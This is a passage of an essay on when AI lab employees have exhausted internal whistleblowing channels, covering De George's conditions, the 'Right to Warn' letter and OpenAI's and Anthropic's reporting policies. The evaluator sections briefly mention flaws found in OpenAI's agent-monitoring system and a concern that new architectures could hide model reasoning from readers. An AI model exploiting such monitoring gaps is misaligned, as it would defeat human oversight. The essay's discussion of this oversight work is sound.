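# When internal reporting channels at AI labs count as exhausted

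## Why employees are expected to report internally first

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. This definition goes back to a version that the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli published in 1985. It covers an employee who writes to a regulator and also, as Steven Mintz explains in Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024), one who calls the company's own hotline. Ethicists judge internal reports and external disclosures differently. An internal report goes to someone the organisation has authorised to receive it, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board of directors. An external disclosure goes to anyone else, such as a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Writers on whistleblowing have long held that employees should try internal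 channels before going outside the organisation. This requirement is the internal-first condition. An employee who has done everything it can reasonably require has exhausted the internal channels.

The condition was developed in debates about cars, rockets and accounting fraud. It is now relevant to staff at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These employees see test results and safety shortcuts that outsiders do not, and many of the dangers that worry them break no law. Insiders matter in other industries too. Tips first exposed 42 per cent of the workplace fraud cases in a 2022 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, while external audits first exposed 4 per cent, according to Ethics Sage.

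Insiders are expected to justify speaking out, even though they are so useful. Boot (2022) observes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that people often see whistleblowing as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is a reason against it even when stronger reasons outweigh it. The employee reveals what the firm entrusted to them and exposes people they work with. The internal-first condition is an attempt to specify when the reasons for doing this are good enough.

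### De George's conditions and the Ford Pinto

The best-known statement of the condition comes from a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto by Richard De George, an American philosopher of business. The Pinto was a small, cheap car with a fuel tank that could rupture when another vehicle hit the car from behind. The case history *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* describes crash tests in which Ford's engineers found signs of trouble after moving the test cars' tanks from above the rear axle to the rear. When one car backed into a wall at 17.8 miles per hour, the welds on the tank split, the filler pipe pulled out and the tank fell from the car. Petrol also leaked in two further tests, in which moving barriers struck a car from behind at 21 miles per hour. The engineers responsible for the components still signed their approval, and the results went up the chain of command to a product meeting whose chairmen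 included the vice president of car engineering. In 1978, after months of defending the fuel system, Ford recalled 1.5 million cars, according to the same case history.

De George wanted to know whether the engineers should have gone to the public. His answer separates what they were allowed to do from what they had to do. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the original wording, which comes to this:

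1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employees make their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors give no satisfaction, they "exhaust the channels available within the corporation, including going to the board of directors".
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company's policy is wrong.
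5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

An engineer who meets the first three of De George's conditions may go public, but has a duty to do so only if all five are met. De George did not think that the Pinto engineers had such a duty, and he warned against picturing engineers as moral heroes who sacrifice everything for public safety. Ethics Sage instead lists all five as conditions for permission, which would forbid an engineer with sound but undocumented knowledge of a lethal defect from ever going public.

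De George's wording also does not strictly require engineers to exhaust internal channels, though most readers have treated this step as a requirement. He offered a "rule of thumb" and wrote that engineers may go public *if* they meet the conditions, not *only if* they do. Taken literally, this means that exhausting the channels helps make disclosure permissible, but it leaves open whether an engineer who skips a step may go public.

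Later versions widened the conditions and softened the demand to exhaust internal channels, and both changes matter for an AI company. De George had written about engineers and the safety of a product. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version in which the harm may come from a product or a policy, which would include a decision to shorten safety testing. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) holds that engineers are in the same moral position as any other suitably placed employee, so the conditions also apply to a policy analyst or a contractor who knows enough. In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon gives a later form of the exhaustion condition, under which employees need to use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable and safe for them. This is a large concession, because it replaces a fixed sequence of steps ending at the board with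 a judgement about how far a particular person can go.

### Bok on dissent, loyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok arrived at a similar rule in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980) by asking what makes whistleblowing so bitter for everyone involved. She identified three elements. Whistleblowers *dissent* by openly disagreeing with a majority or an authority. They breach *loyalty* by reporting on their own organization without being appointed to police it. They also make an *accusation* that particular people are responsible for a particular wrong.

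Each element carries different duties. Someone who dissents in public should be accurate and make sure the matter concerns the public. Someone who accuses should be fair to the accused, and Bok strongly prefers that accusers sign their names, since people can hardly answer an anonymous charge. The condition of reporting internally first comes from loyalty. Bok thinks that sounding the loudest alarm first is disloyal to colleagues and wastes the public's attention, so employees should disclose outside only as a last resort.

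She is one of the main defenders of the condition, but she adds exceptions that De George's list lacks, so it has had limits almost from the start. An employee may skip the ordinary channels when they do not fit the problem, when there is no time to use them, or when the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence anyone who tried.

### The reasons, and what each assumes about the recipient

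There are several reasons to report internally first, and one can stop applying while others still hold. Each depends on the person who receives the report. That person may need to understand the subject, have no stake in the answer, be able to change something, or be safe for the employee to approach.

Loyalty is the reason closest to Bok's. The employee has accepted a salary, the trust of colleagues and access to private information, and in return owes the firm a chance to correct a fault before outsiders hear of it. Ronald Duska argues that no one can owe loyalty to a company, because loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for one another without expecting repayment, and a business hires people for profit. This seems too severe, since employees plainly owe something to their colleagues, but it does raise the question of whom the loyalty is owed to. A manager who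 receives a complaint about her own conduct is not the firm, and an employee who then takes the complaint to the board may serve the firm better than one who reports it only to her. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, so an employee there can appeal to the firm's stated purpose against its managers.

Probably the best reason to report internally first is that the employee may be wrong, because an engineer sees only one part of a system. Someone who evaluates an AI model may find that it gives usable help with a dangerous task, without knowing that a colleague has already built a filter to block such answers. A ten-minute conversation with the right person would clear this up. This reason applies only if the person receiving the report knows enough to spot a mistake and has no motive to claim one falsely.

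How much an employee can learn from a dismissal depends on who reviews the concern. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee thinks a concern is 50 per cent likely to be sound, and that an independent expert dismisses 90 per cent of mistaken concerns and 20 per cent of sound ones. If the expert dismisses this concern, the employee should lower their estimate to about 18 per cent (0.2 divided by the sum of 0.2 and 0.9), and going public would then look rash. Now suppose the reviewer is instead a product manager with a launch date, who dismisses 90 per cent of concerns, whether sound or mistaken. His dismissal should leave the estimate at 50 per cent, so the employee has met the condition of reporting internally but learned nothing about whether the concern is sound. A human-resources officer who cannot follow the technical question produces the same result without any bad motive.

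People inside can also fix a fault faster than people outside. A manager with authority over a model can delay its release the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to learn what the model is. But this is true only if the person who receives the report has the power to act and is willing to use it. Ford's crash results reached a vice president, yet the recall didn't come until 1978. Going up the chain of command also takes time. Roger Boisjoly and fellow engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the evening before it flew in January 1986. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day. Nobody could have asked Boisjoly to take the matter to the board by morning. According to Santa Clara University's case study, more responsive managers or alternative procedures for safety concerns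 might have prevented the disaster.

Reporting internally also usually does less damage. If a company fixes a fault quietly, colleagues keep their jobs, and nobody is publicly accused of something they didn't do, which is hard to undo. The Ethics Centre reads De George's framework as a way to minimize harm to everyone affected, but that includes the public and the employee, whom an internal report may not protect. If the person who receives the report does nothing, it spares the firm but leaves the danger in place. If that person is hostile, the report can make things worse. Kenyon argues that management may use the warning to silence the concern before anyone can remedy or reveal it, and to punish the employee. US law can also leave the employee less protected. *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers* (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2025) describes the Supreme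 Court's ruling that the anti-retaliation protection of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, does not cover employees who report securities violations only internally.

The last reason is confidentiality. An internal report keeps trade secrets, personal data and security details among people already allowed to see them. At an AI company this can also protect the public, since a published account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. This reason depends on the internal recipient using the information rather than burying it. A regulator, or an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, can also protect a secret, so confidentiality is a reason not to tell the public first but a much weaker reason to report inside the company first. Fasterling and Lewis, in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech*, similarly treat uncontrolled leaking as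 a last resort for problems that the organisation has not resolved internally. They prefer structured reporting procedures, though they concede that internal procedures, whistleblowing laws and free-speech rights all work unsatisfactorily in some respects.

### Complicity, audit committees and unequal risk

The arguments so far treat disclosure as a way to prevent harm. Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, thinks this misunderstands whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argues that the "standard theory", his name for the view descended from De George, conflicts with what is known about actual cases and has too many exceptions to hold as a rule.

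Davis finds three paradoxes in the theory. The first is burden. The theory derives the duty to blow the whistle from the ordinary obligation to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. The second is that there may be no harm to prevent, because many disclosures concern fraud or deceit that injures nobody. The third is that whistleblowers seldom stop what they reveal. Davis tests the theory against Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. The testimony could not save the astronauts, who were already dead, but it could prevent a false record of how they died. According to Santa Clara University, Boisjoly's company treated him as a traitor for testifying and eventually placed him on permanent leave.

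Davis, whom Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, derives the whistleblower's obligation from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". Kenyon sets out Davis's conditions. The employee must belong to the organisation voluntarily and know of the wrong through their involvement in the organisation. They must believe that the organisation is acting wrongly, and that their own involvement contributes to a problem that will probably continue unless they report it. These beliefs must be true, and the employee must have good grounds for them.

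No condition on this list involves reporting to a superior or a board. An employee who trains a model that the company is selling on the strength of false safety claims has a reason to speak out, however many times they have raised the problem internally. Internal reporting still matters because, if telling the safety team would end the false claims, it would also end the employee's contribution to them and leave nothing to expose. Under Davis's theory, then, an internal report is worth making when it might work, but the employee does not owe the company further reports that would only be a formality.

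Defenders of the standard theory answer that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of the theory and of the classic cases. Their reply to the paradox of burden is convincing. De George's permission does not depend on how much the whistleblower stands to lose, and his duty arises only when two demanding extra conditions hold. Most people who ruin themselves by speaking have therefore done more than duty required, as their admirers say. The paradox of missing harm is harder to answer, at least for a theory that begins with dangerous products. Davis's theory, which is based on complicity, has a different gap. If someone on an image-generation team happens to learn that another group has hidden a dangerous test result, they have contributed nothing to the concealment, so Davis's theory gives them little reason to speak, while harm prevention gives them an excellent one. An AI employee may need both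 accounts, depending on how close they are to the problem.

W. Michael Hoffman and Mark Schwartz revisited De George's argument in *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), a commentary whose subjects include moral obligation, legal protection and the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Both the law and the committee had changed since the Pinto case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals, requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a procedure for employees to submit accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. An accountant can now write to the directors immediately, without going through each superior as an engineer in the 1970s had to. This undercuts De George's requirement to start with one's superior and work upwards, but not the case for telling someone inside the company.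 Better legal protection also weakens one excuse for silence by making it less risky to speak. Neither change helps an AI researcher much, because the audit committee's procedure covers accounting and auditing matters, not model safety.

Kenyon also objects to the standard theory, arguing that it assumes a single kind of whistleblower, who has access to internal procedures and enough standing to use them safely. Tenure, position and credibility give some employees leverage that others lack, and she thinks this leverage tends to follow race, gender and other social advantages. She proposes a sliding scale on which more privileged employees have a stronger duty to speak. A defender of De George can reply that the softened version of the condition already allows for the employee's safety. It is also far from obvious that a vulnerable employee is better off going to the press, which gives the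 company more to be angry about. But these replies don't refute Kenyon's point about the channel, because the same hotline can be a reasonable first step for a famous researcher and a poor one for a junior colleague whose visa depends on the job.

### The condition in the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies restated the condition in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. The current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

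The signatories objected that they were expected to raise concerns internally first but had no next step if that failed. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also argued that whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated (Stars and Stripes, 2024). They called on the companies to accept four principles. The first is that a company would not use agreements to forbid risk-related criticism or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. The second calls for an anonymous process for raising concerns, and the third for a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets.

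In the fourth principle, the signatories ask companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accept that nobody should release such information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they write, current and former employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

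This moves the burden in De George's condition from the engineer, who has to show that they used the channels, to the company, which has to build an adequate channel before it can expect anyone to use it. An employee at a company without one may go straight to the public. This fits the purposes of internal reporting, since no one can correct a mistake or repair a fault through a channel that does not exist. It fits less well with confidentiality, because the lack of an internal process does not make a dangerous technical detail any safer to publish. The signatories address this only partly, by urging against unnecessary release of confidential information. Unlike De George, they also set no threshold of harm or standard of evidence. A company could fairly complain that these terms would let a sincere but mistaken employee publish its confidential information.

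The process the signatories describe has to carry concerns to the board, to regulators *and* to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, so an employee who follows the letter exactly may reach an outsider at the first step. OpenAI's spokespeople responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline that staff could already use. A hotline that ends inside the company would reach at most one of the three recipients. Still, an employee with a trustworthy, working channel to an independent board probably should not ignore it just because the company has not also arranged one to a regulator. Whether the board channel alone is enough under the letter depends on the word "adequate", which the signatories do not define.

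## The internal channels at frontier AI companies

The "Right to Warn" letter called for a channel to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies on how staff can report dangers, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less. An employee at one of these companies can usually go to a manager, a safety team, the compliance or legal department or an anonymous hotline, and some reports reach the board. How much a report can achieve at each step depends on who appoints the recipient and what the recipient has the power to stop.

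### From a manager to the board

Suppose a researcher thinks her company cut short the safety tests on a model it is about to release. She would normally start with her manager. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, recommends ordinary working conversations for safety concerns, because people need a lot of context to judge them. OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on promptly, but managers owe their jobs to more senior managers, who may want the release to go ahead. A manager can hold back their own team's work, but rarely a launch that many teams share.

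She might turn next to the people responsible for safety. At Anthropic the most powerful of these is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who implements the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Under the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this officer can approve or refuse relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, receives reports that the company has broken the policy, and makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. An employee who reports a breach may therefore be asking the officer to reverse one of the officer's own decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises the company's leaders on risk but leaves the decision to them.

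Lawyers and compliance officers know how to establish facts and keep a name confidential, but they work for the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's 2024 policy routed reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group that tells insiders to be especially wary of channels run by a legal department. OpenAI has since put its Compliance team in charge of coordinating reports. The team can track a concern, bring in experts and escalate it, but the updated policy gives it no power to halt a release.

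California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, lets staff exchange messages with the company without identifying themselves, and OpenAI says it cannot use metadata to find out who wrote. But the Compliance team manages the hotline, so a researcher who writes to Compliance under her own name and then anonymously to the hotline has told the same team twice.

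The board can overrule everyone below it. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appoints the company's directors. A report at OpenAI can go as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee, which, the company announced in September 2024, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Compliance decides whether a report goes that far, and the researcher has no stated right to take her concern to the committee herself. Anthropic's directors, some of whom are chosen by the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, get a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches of the scaling policy, substantiated or not. This is better for an employee who fears that someone below the board will bury her report, but the update can still arrive well after the release she wanted to delay. Anthropic promises the board prompt notice only once it has substantiated a report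 and found a material safety risk.

### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI sorts their reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two very differently. Misconduct means breaking the law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak protection against misuse, a gap in testing before launch, and a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its models.

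People can report misconduct at OpenAI to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal team, security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days of reporting. In some types of cases, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

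None of these deadlines apply to safety concerns. The Compliance team reviews a safety concern with subject experts, who may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are now making it. Otherwise the team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. It promises to say when the review ends, but warns that it will not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction.

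The company has a reasonable case for treating reports of misconduct differently from disagreements about safety decisions. An investigator can establish whether someone falsified an expense claim, but is poorly qualified to decide whether a model needed another month of testing. Experts disagree about such questions in good faith, and a researcher's disappointment is not evidence of wrongdoing. The reviewers try to find out whether the right decision-makers had sufficient information. This helps when a vice president never saw the test results, but if the vice president saw them and launched anyway, the reviewers can close the case without asking whether the launch was a mistake.

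Much therefore depends on how OpenAI classifies a report. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who discovers that a required test never took place usually can't know whether someone skipped it on purpose. If Compliance treats the omission as a safety concern, OpenAI doesn't have to conduct the formal investigation that would determine whether it was intentional.

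OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee and a manager could easily disagree about whether a bad review after a report is retaliation. OpenAI strongly encourages internal reports, but staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress at any time without telling the company first. Journalists are not on its list of outside authorities, and it counts leaks to the media as misconduct.

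This is a considerable improvement on the three-page policy that OpenAI published in October 2024, when it became the first frontier AI company to make its whistleblowing policy public. AIWI had whistleblowing specialists review that version against Transparency International's principles and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. The problems AIWI identified included the legal team's control over reports, the lack of any commitment to keep the employee informed, and confusion about which concerns would trigger an independent investigation. When AIWI discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders, they said they were already revising the policy. In a preliminary assessment of the 13-page 2026 policy, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

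AIWI lists the new deadlines among the improvements, which is too generous for AI safety because OpenAI applied them only to misconduct. AIWI is more convincing about what is still missing. There is no appeal for an employee who disagrees with an outcome and no separate path for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI also found it unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, and whether employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation where the law does not already protect them. It allows that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report has to rely on what is written.

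### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, covered other misconduct. Staff could report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

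The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also requires that staff have more than one recipient to choose from, including an executive who does not report to the officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. That director need not be independent of management, so an executive with a board seat would qualify. Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments include no deadline for the investigation and no right of appeal.

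The narrow scope matters because a policy with fewer fixed requirements gives employees fewer clear breaches to report. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and now regards fixed lists of required controls for future models as too rigid. It prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make about risk. If the officer follows every procedure but accepts a poor argument that a model is safe, a researcher who sees the flaw may have no noncompliance to report.

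She can also criticize Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain its decisions to go ahead with them. Before it approves a report, Anthropic asks staff for criticism of the methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions and can object if the public version is misleading. For a dispute about whether a model is safe, this may well be a better channel than the formal one, because the directors receive the criticism along with the decision, though normally only after it has been made. The directors have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument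 that other developers' systems already create much of the danger.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026, but their employees may still have internal channels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, used both public documents and a survey of the companies in its November 2025 review.

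Google DeepMind's staff can use the channels in Google's code of conduct, which covers employees and the wider workforce and in which Google promises no retaliation. Google also gave the Institute unpublished details about investigations, timeframes and confidentiality. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Institute could not find a public copy. Meta has a hotline with a public address, and its code describes how investigations work. xAI has said that its employees are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In the survey, it also described who oversees reports and its rules on retaliation and confidentiality.

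Outsiders have had little success in getting companies to publish more. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when Transformer asked in late 2025 whether they would publish their policies for AI staff. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company, which he did not name, had responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

### How the policies scored

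In the same review, the Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups. The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so the four criteria specific to AI safety carry the same total weight as the eight on reporting channels.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
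| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Google came first although it had not published its policy, because the Institute gave credit for what companies told it in the survey. The differences among the top three companies are too small to mean much. Anthropic scored 0 for policy accessibility a month before it published its policy. Full marks on that criterion alone would have raised its overall score to about 5.0, ahead of Google. The gap between the top three and the other two companies is large enough to take seriously, though it also depends partly on how much each company chose to disclose.

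The marks for investigation are more useful to an employee than the totals, because they show that the companies' policies were much better at taking in reports than at committing the company to act on them. The Institute gave all five companies 9 out of 10 for having several ways to submit a report, but 0 for a right to appeal, for acknowledging reports within seven days, and for measuring whether the system works.

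Some of these scores are out of date. OpenAI's 2026 policy replaced the one the Institute assessed, and its two-day deadline for acknowledging reports would meet the seven-day standard for misconduct. Anthropic's rule that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to a director is relevant to the criterion for complaints about senior executives, on which the company had scored 7. Neither company has added an appeal process to its published policy.

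### What happens to reports in practice

Employees can't always tell from a written policy what will happen if they report a concern, and the Future of Life Institute kept a separate indicator for what companies had actually done. For example, the Chinese technology company Alibaba promises in its code of ethics that people who report will not suffer retaliation. But the Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes a 2021 scandal in which a vice president resigned after an employee made public accusations, then sued her for defamation. He denied that he had ignored her complaint.

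Case statistics would be better evidence. AIWI ranks companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a hotline. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including procedures, deadlines and appeals. At Level 2, it publishes figures on how staff use the system and the outcomes of their reports, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. According to AIWI, no AI company had reached Level 2 by December 2025. Anthropic came closest, having informally shared some information on usage during an outside review of its scaling policy. It also committed to monitoring the system and to internal and external reviews. Anthropic now plans to have outside reviewers check about once a year whether it kept the scaling policy's main procedural commitments, but they will not judge whether its decisions were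 right.

Even good statistics on internal reports would be hard to interpret. If a lab received no anonymous safety reports in a year, its staff might have had nothing to report, or they might not have trusted the hotline. If it closed nine out of ten reports without changing anything, the employees who made them might have been mistaken, or the reviewers might have approved whatever management wanted. Someone independent would have to read a sample of the cases to find out which. Statistics could at least show how long the lab takes to handle reports and how often the people who make them leave the company soon afterwards.

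### Parent boards and hotline providers

The internal-first condition assumes a clear line between inside and outside, which AI companies have blurred. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, but OpenAI's policy defines "OpenAI" as the company and its subsidiaries, which leaves the Foundation's position unclear. The policy also does not list the Foundation's board among the places to report. Still, most of the reasons for reporting internally apply to that board, because its directors can have a fault corrected and telling them exposes no secret to a competitor or the public. An employee who writes to one of them is probably reporting internally in every sense that matters morally, even without a written procedure. Researchers do approach directors informally. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had spoken to a board member and a senior executive about a proposal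 on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

An employee who uses an outside hotline has still reported internally if the provider delivers the report to the employer. NAVEX, for example, is a separate company from Anthropic, but its tool delivers an employee's report to Anthropic's own staff. An outside provider can make anonymity more credible, because the employer doesn't run the system that receives the message. But the provider has no authority over a model release and no duty to tell a regulator.

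### Evaluators with access to staff

Independent evaluators are the hardest case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. An employee who confided in an evaluator on those terms would be telling an outsider who could not share the information without the company's permission.

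OpenAI gave outside researchers closer access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive material and not to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

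Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators get less access under a three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest tier, conducts narrow investigations and needs approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they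 can challenge.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, and it compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the inspectors away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the terms with it. Experts also raised concerns about independence with Reuters. However, Anthropic's scaling policy requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the organisations that formally review its Risk Reports, and those reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.

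The exclusion of model architecture, meaning a model's internal design, may be the most important limit. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and researchers read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. A different architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. An Anthropic employee who feared that a new design would have this effect could not explain the details to METR. Anthropic says that such information has a high risk of leaking, and this is a serious reason because a rival could copy a valuable design. But the exclusion also prevents evaluators from hearing the full details of a concern that several safety researchers consider urgent.

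On 16 November OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can use some of the same internal resources as the company's researchers and talk to the staff responsible for the work. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The engagements are short and don't include access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, or checks on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents them as a first phase.

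Under its terms as an assessor, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff, including concerns they raise, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from having one employee's misunderstanding published, but it also means that a true account without supporting documents may never become public, even if many employees know it is true.

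Whether talking to an evaluator counts as an internal report therefore depends on what the company has authorised. An Anthropic employee who tells METR about a weak safety test is using a route her employer opened and breaches no confidence. If she describes the architecture to the same person, she has made an external disclosure. People have already lost their jobs over this boundary at OpenAI, which dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers in autumn 2026 over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute the company's account. Even an authorised conversation has limited use as a report, because METR's experts can tell an employee that she has misread a result but cannot delay a release. Someone who wants the model held back still has to reach the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive or the board.

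## What it takes to exhaust a channel

De George told engineers to exhaust the channels inside the company, and the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted protection for people who go public after other processes have failed. Neither explained how an employee can tell when she has reached that point. There are three plausible tests. Under the *steps test*, she must have used every internal channel open to her, ending with the board. Under the *decision test*, someone with authority to act on her concern must have decided what to do about it. Under the *time test*, she need only have waited a reasonable time without a decision.

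Tests based on getting a decision, completing the steps, or waiting long enough can easily give different answers. If a chief executive rejects a researcher's concern within hours and gives reasons, the researcher has a decision but hasn't tried the hotline or the board. If she instead writes to every channel in one afternoon, she has completed the steps but heard from nobody. If she tells only her manager and waits two months for a reply, she has been patient but hasn't tried any other channel.

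The steps test is the easiest to check, but it is a poor guide because it measures effort. A company can make it harder to meet by adding channels, and an employee can meet it by sending six emails in an hour. An extra step is worth taking only if it leads to someone with more authority or a fresh view. The decision test better serves the purpose of internal reporting, which is to let the company correct either the fault or the employee's mistake. But managers could keep an employee waiting forever by not answering, so the time test is needed for cases where no decision comes.

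### What counts as a report

An employee can't meet any of these tests until she has made a report. The report has to be specific, leave a record and go to a person who can act. Complaining in a chat channel that a launch is reckless does not count, because nobody who reads the complaint has to investigate it or do anything about it.

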